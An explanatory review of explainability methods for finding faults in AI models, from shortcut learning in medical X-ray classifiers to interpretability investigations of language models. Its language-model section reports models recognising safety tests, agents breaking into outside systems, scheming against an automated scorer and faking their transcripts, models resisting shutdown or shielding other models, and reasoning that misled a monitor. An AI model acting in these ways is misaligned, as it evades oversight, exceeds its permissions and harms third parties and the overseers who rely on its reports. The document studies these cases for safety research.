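The neural network had a fault of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories. They found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps. The heatmaps for some aeroplane pictures formed a separate group, in which the network relied on the padding that the developers had added at the edges to make each picture square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's answers.

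### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many researchers published models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that three of them had AUCs above 0.93 on test images from COVIDx, a public dataset, but performed much worse on images from elsewhere.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated why. They trained neural networks in the same way as the published models, on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and a much larger set of X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from one American hospital. Because neither source supplied both positive and negative images, a network could get every answer right by recognising the source, without learning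 anything about the disease.

The networks did very well on held-back images from the same two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. If performance is measured from the chance level of 0.5, an AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.73. Simpler models lost as much. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

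DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted image edges, arrows, or the markers that label the patient's left or right side. To check the maps, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

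They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It changed the markers and borders but also how cloudy the lungs looked, so a model could have learned real signs of disease.

DeGrave and Janizek discussed the published study in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their main proposed remedy was to collect different data, with each hospital supplying both positive and negative cases, so that a model could no longer get the answer by recognising the hospital. Janizek added that changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the type of network.

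### Testing at another hospital

DeGrave and colleagues first saw the drop in performance, then used explanations to find the cause. This raises the question of whether external validation (testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data) would have been enough.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had already found a similar fault this way. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could score well by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone, with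 every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would give an AUC of 0.861. A network they trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from each place.

To test whether this difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they trained new networks on samples that were half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

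| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks that looked best at the two training hospitals were the worst in Indiana, and the gap almost disappeared when the rates were equal. This is strong evidence that the difference in rates caused the gap, and it required no explanation of any individual prediction. Heatmaps showed that the network for recognising hospitals used the metal markers in the corners of the X-rays. But on average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the markers would not have solved the problem.

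An external test is often enough to decide whether to use a model at a new hospital, but it is less useful for deciding what to repair. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, a 2026 study of models that detect heart murmurs, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.690 to 0.324 on one outside dataset. The model ranked those patients worse than chance, but the AUC alone doesn't show why.

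Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a prediction model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that respond to only one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate the positive from the negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can only find shortcuts that someone has thought to build a detector for, while a saliency map might reveal an unexpected one.

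External validation also misses any shortcut that works at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could tell a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a COVID-19 model could use either as a clue and still pass an external test. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. This estimate is rough because they didn't measure how much of the rest came from such clues. Zech and colleagues give the clearer example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could then do well at every hospital and still miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

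The asthma rule is the same kind of problem. The pneumonia data already came from 78 hospitals, and another hospital would probably also have given asthmatics intensive care. Only data on patients treated at home, or a trial, could have tested the rule, and a trial would have put asthmatics at risk. The pneumonia case is therefore better evidence for the value of explanation than the COVID-19 case, where an ordinary external test had already revealed that something was wrong.

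### Faults that explanations miss

These cases don't show how often explanations find faults, because researchers have good reason to publish a heatmap that exposes a copyright tag and little reason to publish one that looked normal on a model that later failed. The aeroplane padding is a rare documented miss, and the same team found it only because they had a second method.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) provides some of the missing figures for a related task, spotting individual wrong predictions. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this helped to identify errors when the network's confidence was already known. They fitted a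 formula to NIH cases to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and adding the heatmap measure raised its AUC by at most 0.011 at any site. Refitting the formula with local labels raised the AUC by up to 0.052 for findings that the networks had missed, but did not help to identify false positives. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of them lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps lowered it only to 50.3%.

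Testing with local labels revealed a much more serious fault. The same network had detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH, but at Stanford it detected only one of 121, or 0.8%. It still ranked patients with oedema above most of those without it, with an AUC of 0.83, but the threshold chosen at the NIH was far too high for Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a sample of local patients before using a model.

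They reduced each heatmap to a single number and did not ask radiologists to look at the maps, so their result doesn't rule out the kind of discovery that Lapuschkin and colleagues made. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag by looking at a heatmap and then examining the dataset. A heatmap centred on the chest would not have revealed the problem with oedema at Stanford, because the threshold is not part of the image.

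## Case reports from investigations of language models

Some language models recognise tests and write in their chains of thought that they are being tested. This gives their developers a reason to examine activations. The pneumonia and COVID-19 researchers did not have this reason, because an X-ray model cannot tell that it is being tested at a new hospital.

The companies that built the models carried out most of the investigations below and chose which ones to publish. Like the case reports on prediction models, these reports therefore do not show how often looking inside a model helps. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work because the companies keep the parameters secret.

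### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, on scenarios built to tempt it into harmful actions such as blackmail. Henry (2026) reports the results in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, citing Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios, but in more than 80 it said it suspected a test. If it had not suspected a test, the result would have been reassuring, because 100 independent scenarios without a failure would put the rate of misbehaviour below about 3% with 95% confidence.

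To find out whether the suspicion affected the score, the researchers reduced it inside the model. They looked for directions in the activations that might carry awareness of being tested. One simple way to get such a direction is to give the model the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtract one set of activations from the other:

v = a(fictional) − a(real)

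During the test, the researchers steer the model away from that direction, v, by replacing each activation a with a − s·v, where s sets the strength. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the two sentences produced (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v would be their difference, (2, 0). With s = 0.5, an activation of (4, 5) becomes (3, 5), so only the number that differed between the two sentences changes.

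Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often when steered in this way. With some directions it also began to misbehave, in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though the rate stayed between 0 and 5% in most settings. Random directions had neither effect, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the changes. A direction that separates fiction from reality may still represent more than awareness of tests, in which case researchers cannot remove that awareness without also removing the rest.

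The 8 or 9% comes from the worst settings on scenarios designed to tempt the model, so it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. According to Henry, the previous model's rate was about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also stresses that the steered model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the model's perfect score depended partly on recognising the tests. The model's written remarks already gave reason to suspect this, and steering provided evidence that the model's suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour.

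Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. Recognising tests has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Translating activations into sentences

Researchers can only steer a model away from a concept they have thought of, but a method Anthropic published in May 2026 does not require them to choose a concept in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone.

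Training aims to make the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the text that the verbaliser writes about it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that produces a closer reconstruction. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error was 3, the share would be 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

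This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model, which brought the share of variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training. Afterwards, they checked for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

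Anthropic used these natural language autoencoders (NLAs) when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian, but the NLA explanations had referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples in the data. As with the copyright tag in the horse photographs, people could confirm the fault by checking the data, without having to trust the explanation that led them there.

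In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal component affects an output. The graph showed that the tool's result influenced the reply, but less than the earlier answer did. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, rather than planned to deceive anyone.

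The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Opus 4.6 appeared to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. It then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were strange. In another experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than a random change did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it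 through Anthropic's public interface.

It is harder to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe suspicion directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion in 16% of cases on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, though Claude never mentioned suspecting a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

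Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this measurement by changing things that should raise or lower the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the NLA figure on all six tests, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the figure fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were within noise. This is reasonable evidence that the measurement rises and falls with suspicion. The percentages themselves are less informative, because the researchers read 50 randomly chosen points in each response and counted the response if any point showed awareness. On a blackmail test, this procedure found less awareness than the model had expressed openly in its writing, since the 50 points often missed the relevant passage.

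The explanations also contain made-up claims. One said that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Such errors stayed about as common throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme are more often right than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at neighbouring points are more reliable. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which they can check against the text itself. They have no comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking, and the verbaliser might infer things that are not in the activation.

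Anthropic also compared AI auditors with and without NLAs on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. When auditors could search the data from the first stage of training, where researchers had planted documents about the motive, searching worked well on its own and NLAs added nothing.

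### Unauthorised actions on real systems

In four incidents, Claude models gained access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software and entered a company's database. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

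Anthropic's researchers then questioned copies of the model at different points in the transcript. They also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. The table gives some of the results for Mythos 5.

| Measurement | One condition | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that Claude read as coming from real systems | 1% in its reasoning during the incident | 79% when separate copies saw each item alone |
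| Answers admitting possible real-world harm | 13% when asked normally | 27% when told the question was private |
| Replays in which Claude wrote that the target might be real | About 11% with the original evidence | 88% with clearer signs that it was real |
| Replays in which Claude acted outside the exercise | About 45% with the original evidence | About 45% with clearer signs that it was real |

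Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs of the real internet, but rarely did so while working on the task. Making the signs clearer changed what it wrote but barely changed its actions. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was a live system on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Its previous actions also seemed to make it more likely to continue. It stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits just before its next step, but only 40% of the time when they inserted the reminder three steps earlier.

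The model's internals provided weaker evidence. Of 234 steps in which Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, 44 (19%) had NLA explanations suggesting that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. A second tool compared activations with those that usually come before particular words. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. The 19% figure has no similar comparison, which is a serious gap because NLAs often invent details.

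The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. For 103 of them (4%), the explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so an explanation that mentions a justification may only describe the text. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

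Editing the transcript worked better for the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely. Claude Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for the fictional target of its exercise. It wrote that the company was real and usually said it had permission to enter the system. In the replays it acted against the company about 69% of the time, and adding a business registration record made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access lowered the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. This is good evidence that the model was mistaken about permission, and the researchers found it without needing the model's activations.

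An unreleased research model broke into an outsider's system, then recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model withdrew in only 5.5% of cases. It always withdrew when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the situation was a simulation. Using NLAs, the researchers found a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, they found no evidence that its written reasoning hid a belief that its surroundings were real.

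These findings do not explain why training produced such behaviour, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Its best lead came from another version of the model, which shared the released Mythos 5's training up to a midpoint and then received more exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left some of these exercises out of the released model's training.

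The incident also exposed a weakness in monitoring. When one of Anthropic's automated monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it took the talk of a simulation to mean that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Jacovi and Goldberg had worried that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could mislead a judge. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor in a similar way, whether or not that reasoning was faithful. For the research model, however, the monitor needed the reasoning, since it flagged nothing from the actions alone.

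### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

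METR says its final analysis relied mainly on the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Henry searched the 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". He also quotes METR as saying it could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

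The investigators could still piece together a fairly detailed account of the agents' motives from the transcripts. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

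Written records were an awkward source in this case because the agents believed that the scorer would read them. They researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain successfully faked records of actions. All the examples it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out that some agents had hidden their changes better. Three people also could not read that much text, so METR had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read most of it. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

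Henry, who builds probes, argues that the main model "looked unreadable because it went unread". Activations would have given the investigators evidence that did not depend on what the agents wrote. But NLAs could have covered only a small part of that evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that reading every point becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens (word fragments), and many of METR's transcripts ran to millions. Probes use little enough compute to run on much more text, but researchers have to decide beforehand what each should detect.

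OpenAI's response relies mainly on text and actions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company now examines its agents' chains of thought much more closely and pays more attention to the tools they use. Henry quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring was not running at the time. (Whether chains of thought will stay informative enough for this is a separate matter.)

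METR wants future investigators to be able to look for deeper causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR is asking for, including running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching training data for similar incidents. For more thorough investigations, METR would like developers to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did something similar when it compared versions of Mythos 5, and it has agreed to give METR wide access to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

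### Shutdown resistance in Gemini

Palisade Research reported that some language models interfere with a mechanism for shutting them down while they are working on a task, which raised the worry that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one of its best-known cases. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

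A clearer instruction removed the behaviour entirely, which should not have happened if Gemini had been pursuing its own survival against instructions. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do without an instruction about shutdown.

Palisade tried a prompt saying that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction", but OpenAI's o3 still sometimes resisted, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, and found that their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it was placed. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their standing instructions there.

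Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes another Google DeepMind study, in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once researchers removed language stressing the model's goal. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect other models from shutdown without any such language in the prompt. Reading and rewriting prompts settled the question only for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one environment, and researchers have to repeat the work for other models and situations.

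### From reverse-engineering to immediate uses

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described its team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out in full how a network computes its outputs. The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measure its progress on concrete test tasks. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and developing something more complicated only if those fail.

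One reason was that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", as the team writes in a passage that Henry quotes. Those behaviours involve large models, long chains of thought and complex environments. Nanda, the team's leader, had already given up hope of complete reverse-engineering by his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Simple methods had meanwhile produced useful results. The day after the announcement, Nanda began a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by citing the Sonnet 4.5 case as an influence on his thinking.

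In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic described the verbaliser as a black box, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. Anthropic used it in audits anyway, because auditors often begin with only a vague idea of what went wrong and need suggestions to check. In the arithmetic case, the researchers checked a suggestion from the NLA by analysing the model's components in more detail. Amodei hoped that by 2027 researchers would understand a model well enough to detect most of its problems, and this work is still some way from that.

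Some researchers object to the change. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers judge explanations by the same measures as simpler methods, only work that scores well on those measures survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. It argues that NLAs fail on both counts, because the verbaliser can invent the thoughts that auditors want to monitor. The interpretability company Goodfire remains more ambitious. Henry reports its claim that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though Goodfire calls its audits preliminary and has not begun full audits at that scale.

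The change of priorities gives considerable support to those who would judge AI by its results. Interpretability researchers at a leading laboratory now test their own methods by results and no longer aim for the complete explanations that Hendrycks and Hiscott considered unattainable. The change also weakens the case for requiring developers to explain a model fully before release, since even they have no method for doing so.

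People who judge by results still need to know whether a result means what it appears to mean. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading, which researchers established by changing the model's activations. The Russian replies show a more ordinary benefit of explanation, since even an imperfect one led engineers to faulty training data. Simple methods work best when a model's written reasoning is informative and researchers can run the model again. At OpenAI, the agents were trying to falsify their transcripts and the main model was unavailable, so researchers could not make full use of either the simple methods or the more complicated ones.

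## Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can plant faults in AI models to measure how often explanations help find them, which case reports cannot show. They train a model to make a particular mistake, check that it does, and ask people or a program to find out what is wrong. Since they know the answer, they can count successes, misses and false alarms. They can also run the search without explanations to check whether the explanations helped, since some faults are obvious from a model's outputs.

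Checking that a model has the planted fault can be simple. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to judge age from hand X-rays after pasting a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. They then added the tag to X-rays that a model had put in other age groups, and measured the share that the model now put in the pre-puberty group. They called a model faulty if this share was above 0.85, and sound if it stayed below 0.1 for every group and every signal they had planted.

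### Wolves in the snow

In the best-known experiment with a planted fault, Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier they had trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled 60 more photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures chosen so that the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. The experiment showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be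 using. After the students saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

The change is large, but there was no control group. The students answered the same questions twice about the same pictures. Almost half had thought of the snow the first time, and some of the others might have noticed it on a second look without help.

A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence for LIME. It compared the classifier that sorted posts about Christianity and atheism by their message headers with a second version, from which the researchers had removed many of the misleading words by hand. The original scored 94.0% on held-back posts and the cleaned version 88.6%, so anyone going by test score would have chosen the original. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the original scored only 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%.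 Paid online workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers, and most chose the cleaned version. A cruder explanation method also helped them choose, but LIME helped more.

Testing on the web pages would have given the right answer too, but only after someone had collected them. In a further experiment, workers who did not know the pages existed marked words for deletion from the original classifier. After three rounds, which took each chain of workers under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The explanations were a quick substitute for outside data in this experiment, at least for a fault that a layperson could recognise by reading a list of words.

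### Explanations that hardly depend on the model

A heatmap can look sensible even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They redrew the heatmap after each step. If the heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change as the learned parameters are replaced.

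The simplest method they tested was the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Its heatmaps changed when they ruined parts of the network, as did those of GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however much of the network they had ruined. So did a combination of Guided Backprop and GradCAM.

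In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backprop's heatmaps changed somewhat, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, produced very similar images.

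For some other methods, visual inspection and numerical comparison gave different results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers randomised several layers, its heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original. A developer who only looked at the picture could easily think that the explanation still worked.

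*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the right object, and both passed, which weakens the case against Guided Backprop. In an ordinary photograph, the main object often has the clearest outline, so a method that traces outlines can produce much the same image as one that shows what the network relied on. A plausible heatmap of an ordinary photograph is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

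Researchers have proposed numerical measures of explanation quality to avoid judging by eye, but these measures can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six measures detected the damage. Two of them, complexity and sparseness, rated the damaged explanation as better. Another, infidelity, did not detect the damage in an explanation whose values had been shuffled.

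Complexity and sparseness give better scores to explanations that concentrate on few inputs, without testing whether those explanations match the model. For the loan applicant in the first section, SHAP spread the drop from 0.80 to 0.62 over four inputs, chiefly missed payments and debt. A wrong explanation that attributed the whole 0.18 to the applicant's four years in their current job would get the best possible score on both measures.

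Selbæk and Hammer propose rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation instead. For each input they draw a curve of its effect according to the explanation, add the curves up, and call the result g. They then compare g with the black box f on cases that neither the curves nor the explanation used:

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f)

A score of 1 means that the explanation reproduces the model exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average prediction. When the inputs were unrelated, SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of an input. But SHAP scored highest on real datasets where the inputs were related. The test measures only how well an explanation works as a sum of each input's separate effect, so it would undervalue one that correctly described how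 two inputs work together.

### Which faults attributions reveal

An explanation method might respond to the model and still not help find a particular fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault. In one test, they trained a network on pictures that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was right 97% of the time when it saw only the background, so it had learned to use the background to tell the animals apart. All the attribution methods they tried put weight on the background.

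Next they gave a tenth of the training pictures the wrong label. The heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as one from a network that had learned the right label for it, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where identical heatmaps score 1. This is not very surprising, because a heatmap shows where in the picture the evidence lies, and a bird labelled "dog" is still in the same place.

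The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw the pictures, the predictions and the heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the model. With heatmaps from the plain gradient, the median rating was 4 for a sound model, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. The testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels most firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. When the model relied on backgrounds, many said the heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended the model anyway. Every tester had heatmaps, so the study does not show how much the heatmaps helped.

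The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a control group. It also tested a harder, more realistic case, in which the person checking the model doesn't know what the shortcut might be. The planted signals were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

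| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, so a user has to think of "hospital tag" before it can help. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning, though the ratings are slightly more favorable than that. Unwarned participants with heatmaps gave the faulty model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. Those shown influential training examples also gave it a 3, but they gave the sound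 model the same rating, so the examples seem to have made them cautious in general.

A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the picture contains one, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of a faulty model with those of a sound one on X-rays with no tag. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for similarity, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But a hospital that buys one model has no sound copy to compare it with, and nothing in the heatmap of an untagged X-ray points to the tag.

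False alarms were also common. When the researchers gave a tagged X-ray to a sound model, the heatmaps still moderately highlighted the tag, although the model ignored it. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this mistake with the horse photographs by cutting the tag out and checking whether the prediction changed.

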